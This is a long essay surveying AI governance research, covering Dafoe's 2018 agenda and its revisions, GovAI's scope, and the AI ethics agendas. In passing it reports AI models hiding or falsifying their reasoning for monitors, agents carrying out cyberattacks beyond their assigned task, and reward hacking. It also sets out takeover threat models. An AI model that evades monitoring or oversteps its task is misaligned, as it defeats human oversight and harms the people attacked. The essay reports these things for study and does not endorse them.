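# How AI governance research defines its problem: advanced AI or current AI

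## What AI governance means and where its two research traditions came from

AI governance is the set of norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). The term also covers research that studies these arrangements and proposes new ones. Researchers disagree about which AI the field should focus on. Some study systems already in use, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores calls to a child-protection hotline. Others study systems far more capable than any that exist today, and the institutions people might need before such systems arrive.

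In *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe distinguishes two senses of the term. In the descriptive sense, AI governance is the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape AI, whether good or bad. In the normative sense, it is the aspiration that these arrangements produce good decisions, which for Dafoe means effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive ones. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cover both senses in one phrase, the systems that "govern or should govern" AI. A country with no AI law still has AI governance in the descriptive sense, since its courts apply older laws and its companies follow their own rules, but whether it has AI governance in the normative sense is debatable.

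AI governance includes decisions made by companies as well as governments. Sastry and colleagues therefore use "policymaker" for decision-makers at AI companies and standard-setting bodies as well as for lawmakers. Many AI developers now publish a frontier AI safety framework, a document that sets out which safeguards the company will add if its models reach a given level of dangerous ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most such commitments are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of the practices into law. Also in 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models before release because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

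### The vocabulary

General-purpose AI can do many different tasks, unlike narrow AI, which does one task or a few similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results.

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given moment, so a model can drop out of the frontier simply because better ones have appeared. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats it as a subset of general-purpose AI. A 2023 overview, *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, cites a well-known paper that reserves the term for highly capable models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. On that reading, a dangerous model stays "frontier" even after competitors overtake it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also includes the most capable systems in specialised domains, along with the software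 agents and robots that developers build on such models. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several competing definitions, one of which is that the term is hype, and concludes that there is no agreed definition.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Sastry and colleagues regard it as one of the most reliable indicators of a system's potential impact, other things being equal, and developers can measure it. It is still a proxy, because some specialised systems achieve impressive results with far less compute than frontier models, and better algorithms make models more capable with the same amount of compute. Some governments have nonetheless set numerical thresholds for training compute.

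Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. Definitions differ on how much of that range a system must cover. Bengio and colleagues require it to match or surpass people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) require only that it can do most economically valuable work. They also describe a definition that scores AI against a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 27 percent and its successor, GPT-5, scores 57 percent, with memory among the weak spots. More evidence about what a system can do may not settle whether it is AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the dispute over a 2023 claim that an early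 frontier model showed "sparks" of AGI, in which both sides largely agreed on what the model could do but disagreed about whether it counted. The paper also notes that leading AI companies each circulate a definition suited to their own plans.

Superintelligence is still more advanced AI, vastly better than the best human minds across many general domains. The advantage must span many domains because computers have long beaten people at arithmetic and chess.

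The term "transformative AI" classifies AI by its effects. One common definition requires a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and Dafoe's requires radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. An unused superintelligence would therefore not qualify, although a large collection of narrow systems could if their combined effects were big enough.

"Advanced AI" is a looser term than any of these. In governance discussions it generally means AI substantially more capable than what exists at the time of writing, so it refers to different systems in a 2018 paper than in a 2026 paper.

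### Two origins

The best-known source of the writing on future systems is *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014). Bostrom argues that people might build a superintelligence in several ways. One is through a "seed" system that improves itself, becomes better at improving itself, and so passes human ability in what he calls an intelligence explosion. He thinks the likely result is catastrophe unless people prepare carefully. They can set the starting conditions, so they have to work out beforehand how to deal with the danger. If he is right, research that begins only once the system exists will come too late.

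Critics objected to this approach. Wilks (2019), a computer scientist lecturing at Gresham College in London, complained that Bostrom had declared AI dangerous without any detailed diagnosis of its methods, goals and successes. Part of the field moved towards existing systems anyway. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace how a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned the philosophical worry into technical problems that engineers could work on. One was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the job its designers wanted. This line of work became known as AI safety. Roytburg and Miller also stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources and treats reducing extinction risk as a moral priority.

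The governance research that developed alongside AI safety covered more than the risk of losing control of AI. Dafoe, whose 2018 research agenda defined the field's problem in terms of advanced AI, names four clusters of extreme risk in the Handbook chapter. One is failure to control AI. The other three are inequality and entrenched authoritarian rule; war between great powers; and competition that forces everyone to give up things they value, such as safety or privacy, to keep up. Even an AI that people fully control could contribute to any of these three.

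The second tradition, usually called AI ethics, began with the study of algorithms that institutions were already using. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) says it grew out of older research on the social effects of algorithms and gained momentum as deployed systems caused visible, documented harm. Its scholars asked whether these systems treated groups fairly, who was accountable for their mistakes, and whose interests they served.

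By 2018 these scholars had their own conferences. The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, then known as FAT\* and since 2020 as ACM FAccT, first met that February at New York University's law school. According to the conference's website, it grew out of workshops that had run for more than four years, and the organisers expected over 450 people from computer science, statistics, the social sciences, law and public policy. One of its two prize papers examined a risk-prediction tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used to help staff decide which calls to a child-maltreatment hotline to investigate. The first contributed paper in the *Proceedings of the 1st Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018) is about discrimination in targeted online advertising. Both papers studied technology that already existed. The other main venue, the AAAI/ACM Conference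 on AI, Ethics, and Society, also dates from 2018.

Roytburg and Miller sum up the contrast as control versus justice. When a system causes harm, safety researchers tend to suspect that its designers gave it the wrong objective, while ethics researchers tend to ask who chose the objective and what older inequality the data carried into the system. The same difference appears in their writing on governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied 3,555 papers for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* and found that ethics papers mostly treat governance as a means of assigning liability and keeping institutions accountable, while safety papers focus more on keeping systems technically robust and reliable.

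The two groups are divided, but many researchers' own work draws on both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh place 95.4 percent of the papers in a category they call disengagement, meaning the papers neither engage much with the other field nor combine its ideas with their own. This figure includes many papers that had no particular reason to engage with the other field. A technical paper on data errors, for example, can omit the literature on workplace surveillance without any hostility. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 conference papers and found that over 80 percent of collaborations stayed within one community. But about half of the researchers with at least two papers in their data had some work that used vocabulary from both sides.

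### Which systems, which effects, which probabilities

Anyone who writes a research agenda, founds an institute or drafts a law on AI has to decide whether it covers systems on the market, the most capable systems, or systems nobody has built yet. They also have to decide which effects count, how large those effects must be, and how probable a harm must be to deserve attention now.

A hiring algorithm and an AI that automates AI research can illustrate the two research traditions. A company uses the hiring algorithm to rank applicants, so researchers can study the applicants, the recruiters and the firm that sold the software. They can compare selection rates between groups, examine the data behind the rankings and interview rejected applicants. Possible remedies include audits, a right to challenge the decision (called recourse), legal liability, and participatory methods that give affected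 people a say in the design. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found recourse and participatory methods almost entirely on the ethics side of the papers they collected.

An AI that automates AI research would do all or nearly all of the work of designing, testing and improving the next generation of models. The worry is a feedback loop in which each generation speeds up the arrival of the next. The people to study here are the staff of a few frontier laboratories, and there are no affected individuals, such as rejected applicants, to interview. Useful evidence would include the share of research work that AI already does and the length of the tasks it can finish alone. The companies hold much of this evidence internally. Sarma and colleagues argue that the laboratories are best placed to monitor it and that outsiders working from indirect signals would do so far less reliably. They add that each company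 has reasons not to disclose its numbers, which could help competitors or attract regulators. They therefore discuss remedies such as standard internal measurements and agreements to share information. They also suggest that planners who had assumed slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI systems come to automate more than half of AI research.

This second system is harder to sort because it is no longer purely hypothetical. In February 2026, OpenAI described a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as its first that was "instrumental in creating itself". AI research is already partly automated, though full automation was still a forecast when Sarma and colleagues wrote. Researchers who study only deployed systems have to decide at what point between partial and full automation to start paying attention.

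The standard of evidence shifts along with the subject. Bengio and colleagues note that some risks, including harms from AI-generated media, now have robust empirical support, while the case for others depends on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Researchers also disagree about what good evidence looks like even for harms they can observe. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 specialists in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Nearly everyone valued research with human participants in principle, but technical researchers tended to value it less than their colleagues did. (The interviewees had volunteered, and many already did such work, so the interviews probably lean in its favour.)

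The hiring algorithm already exists, so the open questions are how much harm it does and to whom. Research on systems that don't yet exist also needs a forecast, and forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116. These dates were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in a survey conducted one year before. Researchers who planned around the first date would feel much more urgency than those who planned around the second.

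Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments could get round this by treating AI as defence planners treat other threats, preparing for contingencies that are plausible and serious without first agreeing on how likely they are. This helps a small research group less than a ministry with a large planning staff, because the group can study only a few of the many plausible and serious contingencies and has to make some judgement of likelihood to choose among them. Clearer definitions would remove only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about when such systems will arrive and how dangerous they will be.

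## The 2018 Oxford agenda that defined the problem as advanced AI

In August 2018 Dafoe published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, which directed the new Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) towards AI systems that nobody had built. He founded GovAI the same year at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom was director. GovAI, which became an independent non-profit in 2021, credits the agenda with helping to define the field.

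### What the agenda counts as advanced

Dafoe defines the AI governance problem as devising "global norms, policies, and institutions" that best ensure "the beneficial development and use of advanced AI". He separates this from AI safety, which deals with the technical side of building AI. Governance deals with whether the people who build and use advanced AI have the incentives, time, training and organisational support to make it benefit humanity.

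In a footnote he explains that "advanced AI" means systems "substantially more capable (and dangerous) than existing (2018) systems". They don't have to be general in the way AGI is. A narrow system would count if it broke into computer networks far better than any hacker or any software of 2018. For comparison, Dafoe thought the AI of 2018 was near or above human level at translating languages, categorising images, recognising faces and driving cars. It still failed at Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to see what a pronoun refers to. (In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy.)

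The agenda concentrates on transformative AI, which Dafoe defined as AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. He deliberately set this threshold between two existing uses of the term. Holden Karnofsky, writing in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, had required a transition as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Other people used "transformative" for the routine reorganisation of an industry.

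A lower bar lets researchers learn from and contribute to the much larger discussion of AI's effects, most of which is not about revolutions, but he admits that it may also distract them from the most important impacts. He accepts this risk because big changes often start small. The first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. Even inventors misjudge these things. In 1901, two years before he and his brother built their first powered aeroplane, Wilbur Wright said that men would not fly for fifty years.

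This is a good reason to watch small developments, but it makes the field hard to limit, because researchers can't know in advance which modest-looking inventions might become as important as the steam engine.

### Four risks and three research clusters

Dafoe worries about four kinds of catastrophe. The first is totalitarian rule that nobody can overthrow, because lie detectors, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors shift power from the public to a leader. The second is war between great powers. A country might attack early if AI was about to shift the balance of power, or a crisis might escalate faster than people could manage. The third is that people might build broadly superhuman systems whose goals don't fully match human values, which could end in extinction. A race between developers makes this more likely, since developers in a hurry may not spend the time and money that safety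 work takes. The fourth is the erosion of values through competition, which could happen even if the other three were avoided.

Only the extinction scenario requires AI that is superhuman across the board. Narrow systems could run the lie detectors, the surveillance and the weapons.

The agenda divides the research into three clusters and compares them to parts of planning a new city. The "technical landscape" is like the price and strength of steel. It covers what AI might become able to do, in what order and how fast, and how hard it will be to make safe. "AI politics" covers the different things that firms, governments, researchers and the public want from AI, as developers, residents and businesses want different things from a city. It includes inequality, surveillance, trade and the danger of an international race. "Ideal governance" is like the city's master plan. It covers what people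 would build if they could cooperate, and which values it should serve.

The clusters depend on each other. For example, one early technical question is whether many powerful capabilities could arrive almost at once. If they could, Dafoe notes, much of his proposed research on the order in which they arrive would be wasted. Governments would also have no period of partial change in which to practise.

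### The reasons for the focus

Dafoe gives different reasons for three choices. He argues for studying the governance of advanced AI because the stakes are large, the subject is neglected, and the effects cross borders and generations. He writes more about risks than opportunities because work on risks is time-sensitive and markets provide weak incentives for it. He adds that many people are loss-averse, so preventing a loss does them a lot of good. His only stated reason for focusing on extreme risks rather than moderate ones is that his intended readers already did.

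Dafoe writes that the consequences of AI could plausibly "dwarf other global concerns". In 2020 he cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years: 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. These are one person's judgements. If Ord's figure for AI is ten times too high and his other figures are right, AI is still ten times as likely as nuclear war to cause such a catastrophe, but less likely than engineered pandemics. So AI may well be among the most serious global concerns, but whether it dwarfs the others depends on a probability that nobody can measure.

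High stakes aren't unique to future systems either. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, his slides for the machine-learning conference NIPS, Dafoe lists mass unemployment, mass surveillance and threats to nuclear stability as extreme challenges from near-term AI.

Neglect did give researchers a reason to focus on future systems. In 2018, researchers on fairness and accountability already had their own conferences, while Dafoe described scholarly attention to the "AI revolution" as negligible. This reason has weakened the most since then. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the centre received 18,000 applications for its three-month fellowships in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and hosted 81 fellows. Its spending also almost doubled, to $11.9 million. But applications only measure how many people want to do the work, and GovAI reports that expertise inside governments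 is still uncomfortably scarce.

Dafoe describes AI's risks as negative externalities across borders and generations, meaning harms to people other than those responsible. Current AI can already have effects across borders, as when a social-media algorithm built in one country disrupts politics in another. Effects across generations are more distinctive of advanced AI, because few present harms are as permanent as extinction or an unbreakable tyranny would be. But Dafoe also gives these externalities as a cause of the neglect, so the two reasons partly overlap.

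The argument from time-sensitivity is that risks often need anticipating sooner than opportunities. A society can usually gain a missed benefit later, but it may not recover from a catastrophe. The difference is smaller for individuals, because a delayed benefit can come too late for them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. The argument also assumes that early research helps, which Dafoe did not properly address until 2020.

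Market incentives can work against safety or for it. Companies profit from capable AI, and Dafoe expects them to do less about harms that fall on everyone else. Amodei has tried to get companies to compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top, and there is some evidence that this works. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Those companies, he says, usually became more interested in the practice afterward. The blogger likes the mechanism but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which draws others into that race. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's own stock-market filing warned investors that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors and reduce its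 revenue. The filing is better evidence than an essay because a company takes a legal risk if it misleads investors in a filing.

The market argument also applies to current AI. Someone wrongly rejected by a hiring algorithm is not a customer of the firm that sold it and has little commercial power over that firm.

Dafoe openly explains that the agenda's emphasis reflects its audience of scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritise extreme stakes, many of them in the effective altruism movement. This gives readers with other priorities no reason to share that emphasis. It also describes the people who use the research less accurately than it once did. GovAI now advises AI companies and public bodies in Britain, the European Union and the United States, although its main funders still include Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

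Dafoe says in his preface that the agenda's focus on extreme risks isn't necessarily meant to imply that they are highly probable, or even that they are the most important risks. In his slides, he calls it a common misunderstanding that people who study a technology's risks must think those risks probable. They only have to think that attention could reduce them.

Dafoe's argument depends on the probability of advanced AI being more than negligible, and for that probability he relied on a survey of AI researchers. The median respondent gave about a 10 percent chance that AI would be better than all humans at all tasks within a decade, and about 25 percent within two decades. Dafoe warned that these researchers were not known to be good forecasters. His 2022 handbook chapter gives slightly lower figures of 8 and 22 percent.

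### Moving the base year

If the base year in Dafoe's footnote stays at 2018, companies already sell advanced AI. GovAI describes the most impressive systems of ten years ago as "more or less toys", good at Go and Atari games. By the start of 2026, people with no technical background were using AI to build complex software. In 2025, GovAI researchers found that language models had already passed thresholds of biological capability that experts had not expected them to reach until after 2030. These models are therefore more capable and more dangerous than the systems of 2018, which is all the footnote requires. By this definition, a hiring tool built on one of these models also counts as advanced AI.

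If the base year is 2026, the same models count as current AI, and advanced AI means the models that come after them. The term's meaning moves with the base year, so by 2034 it will refer to a later set of models.

It is also unclear whether an "existing" system has to be one that the public can use, a question that hardly mattered in 2018. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than anything they have released. These models are current AI to the staff who test them but advanced AI to the public. The table sorts four kinds of system under each reading of "existing".

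| System | Base year 2018 | Base year 2026, released systems only | Base year 2026, everything built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition from 2018 | Current | Current | Current |
| Best public model, late 2026 | Advanced | Current | Current |
| Best unreleased model, late 2026 | Advanced | Advanced | Current |
| AI that surpasses people in virtually every field | Advanced | Advanced | Advanced |

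When Dafoe reused the footnote in 2020, he changed 2018 to 2020 and left the rest of the definition alone, which suggests he wanted the year to move. A moving year lets a research community keep its name and mission as technology improves, but it also means that nobody can ever say advanced AI has arrived, so no prediction about its arrival can fail. A fixed year makes such predictions testable, but AI met the 2018 definition some time ago, so the term no longer separates the agenda's subject from most other research on recent AI.

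The term "transformative AI" avoids the problem because its definition refers to effects and contains no date. The test is whether AI has radically changed welfare, wealth or power, and that test stays the same from year to year. But the answer may come late. A company deciding whether to release a model next month can test what the model does, but it can't yet measure the model's effects on the world.

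### The laboratory scenario and autumn 2026

Dafoe motivates the agenda with a scenario he calls urgent, "though not implausible". In a year's time, a leading laboratory concludes that with a big push it could probably reach, within 6 to 24 months, new superhuman capabilities in strategic domains such as cyber-operations, persuasion, engineering, science and perhaps AI research. The laboratory knows that breakthroughs are close, but not which will come first, how to build the systems safely or how best to deploy them.

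Something quite similar happened, though it took eight years instead of one. On 12 September 2026, the Associated Press, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down*, reported Amodei's warning that within six to 12 months AI could be able to lead a swarm that takes over the entire internet. According to the Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he gave the warning because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task in an incident involving another AI company, Hugging Face.

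In November, Mills described rapid advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Three of these four fields are on Dafoe's 2018 list. The advance in mathematics is the easiest to check. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

Dafoe's scenario differs in some details from what happened in 2026. He imagined one laboratory, but two were at the front. He also imagined a breakthrough still to come, but some superhuman results had already arrived. Mills reports, however, that the internal models had yet to surpass people in virtually every field. A third difference is that Amodei, the head of a leading laboratory, publicly argued for going slower. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in late November, proposed principles for legislation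 and described voluntary steps by Anthropic. Tech Trenches reports that one of these steps was to delay training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks.

The evidence for all this is uneven. Mills relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources. Amodei's company went public eleven days before the second essay, which gave him commercial reasons to look both powerful and responsible. The proof does not depend on either of them, and OpenAI itself disclosed the July hack.

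Dafoe's questions about what to do in such a situation were still largely unanswered. He had asked which deployment plans would be best, and in November Mills found employees debating whether to release new frontier models, keep them for internal use or stop training them. Dafoe had also asked what international arrangements could prevent a race. Amodei wanted democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Alberto describes the first reactions in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*: the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the proposal, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and a Chinese state newspaper called it an attempt to preserve American dominance.

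Dafoe also asked in the agenda, less prominently, how far outsiders would be able to observe whether an AI system is safe, since agreements between rivals depend on checking. That question has become very important. Tech Trenches complains that outsiders can't verify the six-week delay, because only Anthropic knows when training was due to start and when it really does. Amodei's September plan would partly remedy this by having each frontier company admit a team of outside evaluators and give them access like that of employees, which at Anthropic includes desks, badges and laptops.

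### The 2020 post: more kinds of AI, and research as preparation

In September 2020 Dafoe published a follow-up on the field's opportunities and "theory of impact" (how research is supposed to lead to better outcomes). He wrote it mainly for longtermists, people who give great weight to the long-term future, and told them to prepare for more conventional kinds of AI as well as superintelligence.

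Dafoe describes three perspectives. From the superintelligence perspective, the danger is an AI agent, or a few of them, vastly more intelligent than people. The focus is then on the laboratories most likely to build one, and this perspective makes most sense if progress is sudden. From the ecology perspective, there are many varied AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. Together they might exceed human abilities in important tasks without any single system taking over. From the general-purpose-technology perspective, AI resembles steam power or electricity, and "even mundane AI" can transform societies through cheaper surveillance, lower demand for labour or shifts in military power. He considers this perspective the closest to what most economists and policy analysts think.

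The perspectives are compatible. Someone who worries mostly about superintelligence still has to understand the economy and the geopolitics in which it would appear.

They also change what counts as a risk. Many analysts divide AI risks into misuse, where somebody intends harm, and accidents, which developers should have prevented. In an earlier Lawfare essay with Remco Zwetsloot, Dafoe had argued that this leaves out structural risks, which arise from the competitive environment where people develop and use AI. His example in the 2020 post is the combustion engine, which led to urban sprawl, new forms of warfare and climate change. It is hard to blame any one person for these. Similarly, better satellite-image analysis and undersea sensors might make a nuclear power fear for its ability to retaliate, and so raise the risk of war, even if everyone involved is competent and no system malfunctions.

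This widened the field considerably. The 2018 agenda considered mundane technology mostly as a possible source of transformative surprises. In 2020, Dafoe presented it as a possible route to existential catastrophe, or at least a "risk factor" that makes one more likely. He compares reducing such risks to preventing cancer, where policies that reduce smoking can achieve more than investments in chemotherapy.

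In the post, Dafoe also responds to the objection that nobody can usefully study systems that don't exist. He concedes much of this. He thinks any attempt to write a plan for the international control of AI many years ahead is almost guaranteed to fail, but is still worth making because it benefits the people who make it.

He distinguishes two models of research. In the product model, research is valuable for the written answers it produces, as vaccine research is valuable for the vaccine. In the field-building model, most of the value comes from researchers becoming more competent, gaining authority and contacts, and forming a larger network of people who are ready when somebody has to make a decision. He estimates that perhaps 80 percent of the value of AI governance research comes from field-building. He thinks the written product matters more in AI safety research but still accounts for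 less than half of the value.

Nuclear weapons are his main historical case. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control. When governments tried to establish it in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on things nobody could have planned for in 1913, such as the details of atomic technology, relations with the Soviet Union and the characters of a few officials. People with broad knowledge and access to power were more useful then than an old plan would have been.

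This argument is a fairly good answer to the claim that early research is useless, but a weaker one to the claim that researchers should study current AI instead. If most of the value lies in trained people, they could train on problems where they would find out sooner whether they were right. The 80 percent figure is also a guess, with no calculation behind it. Members of the field did later reach influential positions. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, introduces Dafoe as director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. The people he thanked in 2018 included Amodei and Jade Leung, who became the British prime minister's AI adviser. They might have reached these positions without the agenda, and the positions don't show that they make good decisions.

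Dafoe expected the balance to change. In a note, he says the product model becomes more appropriate as particular problems become clearer and need a written solution.

### The 2022 chapter: an inclusive field and scalable governance

Dafoe's 2022 chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* revises the four risks. It groups robust totalitarianism with inequality and social turbulence, including a falling share of income for workers and online communication that polarises people. The section on misaligned AI no longer mentions extinction, though the chapter discusses existential risk elsewhere. That section now begins with the old political problem of keeping armies, corporations and parties under control, and treats the control of AI as a similar problem that will become entangled with it. Readers who find rogue AI far-fetched can accept this version more easily.

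The chapter still emphasizes "significantly more advanced" AI, but Dafoe presents the 2018 description of the field as "one formulation". A later literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, gives a wider one. Dafoe wants the field to include people with different motivations. He thinks it is unhelpful, and often wrong, to describe AI ethics and work on existential safety as opponents, and cites a 2020 paper by Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, who split the contrast between near-term and long-term research into four separate dimensions.

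The 2018 agenda proposes "scalable governance", meaning work on pressing problems that will also help with extreme ones later. This follows the example of AI safety research, which turned from thought experiments to existing systems, looking for methods that would still work on more powerful ones.

In 2025, GovAI researchers proposed shared technical systems for AI agents, such as protocols that tie each agent to an identifiable user. GovAI argues that these systems would help hold someone accountable today when a user tells an agent to break the law, and would also prepare society for more advanced agents.

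It is hard to know beforehand which solutions will scale. For some time, researchers had models write out their reasoning, which let monitors catch dangerous plans as they formed. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the monitors. The method worked on earlier systems, and anyone looking for scalable solutions might reasonably have chosen it. Dafoe offers no way to tell such a method from one that will last. Rules about access may hold up better than rules about a particular technique, since an evaluator working on site can change techniques when the old one fails.

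In his 2020 revision, Dafoe widened the range of technologies and causes that someone worried about extreme risk should study. His 2022 revision opened the field to researchers who do scalable work on present problems without caring much about superintelligence.

### GovAI's scope in 2026

At the start of 2026, GovAI still described its mission as helping decision-makers "navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI", without specifying a base year for "advanced". Its director, Ben Garfinkel, writes that the transformation has begun, so the main remaining question is how decision-makers can steer it. He also says that they often lack basic information about current systems, such as how much AI is raising productivity or whether it makes any form of terrorism easier.

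In a September 2025 version of its website, GovAI describes its central focus as the threat that general-purpose AI may pose to security, both today and in more extreme forms later. It also supports research on unemployment, inequality, privacy and unaccountable decisions by companies, because it considers the solutions to many of AI's risks intertwined.

Much of the research in the annual report studies AI that people already use. In one randomised trial, AI tools raised productivity by 34 to 140 percent on most of the legal tasks tested. Another study estimated that language models could directly affect an average of 17 percent of workers' tasks at American companies, and 47 percent if firms built the models partly into their other software. The threat-modelling team, by contrast, studies both frontier and future systems, and its work covers possible attacks on the electrical grid.

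GovAI's plans for 2026 cover a similar range. It expects to help AI companies comply with new legal requirements in California, New York and the European Union. Dafoe thought this kind of written, practical work would become more valuable as problems became clearer. GovAI also wants to start work on military uses of AI, society's ability to withstand AI's harms, and the automation of AI research.

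## Research agendas that begin with AI already in use

GovAI came to study current AI because of its concern about future systems, but other researchers have started from the AI that governments and companies already use. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) propose research on the rules that states, companies and international bodies are writing for AI. The AI Now Institute, which Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded in New York in 2017, studies the companies that build and sell AI and looks for ways to limit their power.

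### Tallberg and colleagues: mapping rules and judging them

Tallberg and colleagues, most of them political scientists, cite Dafoe's 2018 agenda as an earlier call for research on AI governance in general. They narrow the subject to global governance, which they define as any rule-making beyond the nation-state, including regional rules such as the EU's. They define AI broadly. They write that, in the most basic sense, a machine is intelligent if it can do tasks that would require intelligence in a person, so software that follows a complicated decision tree counts.

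They start from a count of things that have already happened. Between 2015 and 2021, according to a Council of Europe inventory, national authorities launched 154 initiatives to regulate AI and international organisations launched 166. Tallberg and colleagues put the international activity down to AI's effects across borders and to the companies that develop it, which operate in many countries at once. (The inventory gives a statement of principles the same weight as a binding law, so it measures activity better than it measures regulation.)

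The empirical half of the agenda starts by describing how international rules on AI arise and what form they take. Lawyers can reinterpret an old rule, for example by applying the law of war's principle of proportionality to autonomous weapons. States can amend an existing treaty, as they did in 2015 when they added provisions on autonomous vehicles to the 1968 Vienna convention on road traffic, or write new rules, such as the EU's AI Act. Researchers can then place each rule on five scales: general or limited to one application, centralised or scattered, binding or voluntary, public or private, and military or civilian.

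Tallberg and colleagues provisionally found that the rules for AI were mostly voluntary, mostly public and heavily decentralised. They call this a regime complex, a web of overlapping rules with no central institution like the World Trade Organization. Earlier research on regime complexes suggests looking for behaviour such as governments and companies taking an issue to whichever forum will treat them best.

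The next task is to explain why the rules look like this. Power is one possible explanation, since the EU can use the size of its market to spread its own standards, as it did with data protection. Shared interests are another, because states might all gain from an agreement that stopped them undercutting one another's regulations. Ideas may matter too, and civil-society groups seem to have had some influence on how EU policy treats fundamental rights. Tallberg and colleagues also ask what companies and campaigners want, whether they have access to policymaking, whether they take part, and whether they change the result. Researchers can answer much of this with interviews, documents and attendance lists.

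The normative half concerns the standards the rules should meet. Tallberg and colleagues concentrate on justice, which is about who owes what to whom, and democracy, which is about who has political power over whom. Either can apply to a procedure or to its outcome. They think most work on fairness in AI deals with procedure, such as whether a recruitment algorithm systematically favours men. A company could remove that bias and the outcome might still be unjust, if some people lost their jobs to automation and others took all the gains.

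Tallberg and colleagues also think researchers have neglected democratic procedure. Google and the EU have both declared that AI should not reinforce biases. Tallberg and colleagues argue that it may matter a great deal whether Google or the EU issues such a rule, and where the issuer's authority comes from. One difference is that European voters can remove some of the people who write EU law.

Almost none of this research depends on how capable AI becomes. A researcher can compare treaties or trace a company's lobbying without any view on when AGI will arrive, and the findings remain valid if forecasts change. Forecasts appear mainly as background, where Tallberg and colleagues repeat Dafoe's worry that states racing for an advantage might overlook safety.

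However, the agenda gives little help with priorities. Its map would include both a UNESCO recommendation and an agreement to stop training a dangerous model, but the five scales would not show which mattered more. Judging that requires estimating the stakes, and because the technology changes so fast, the estimate will include a forecast.

### The AI Now Institute: concentrated power

AI Now grew out of a 2016 symposium on the near-term social and economic effects of AI. Its 2017 annual report recommended that public agencies in fields such as criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education stop using "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders can't examine. At that time, the institute mainly criticized particular tools and the agencies that used them. By 2023, its leaders were arguing that AI is fundamentally about the concentration of power in large technology companies.

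*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) argues that this concentration grew out of a finding from around 2012, that existing algorithms gave much better results with more data and computing power. The large technology companies already had both, and hired the people who knew how to use them. New companies still depend on the large ones. Microsoft backs OpenAI, Amazon and Google back Anthropic, and when American prosecutors asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it to reach customers.

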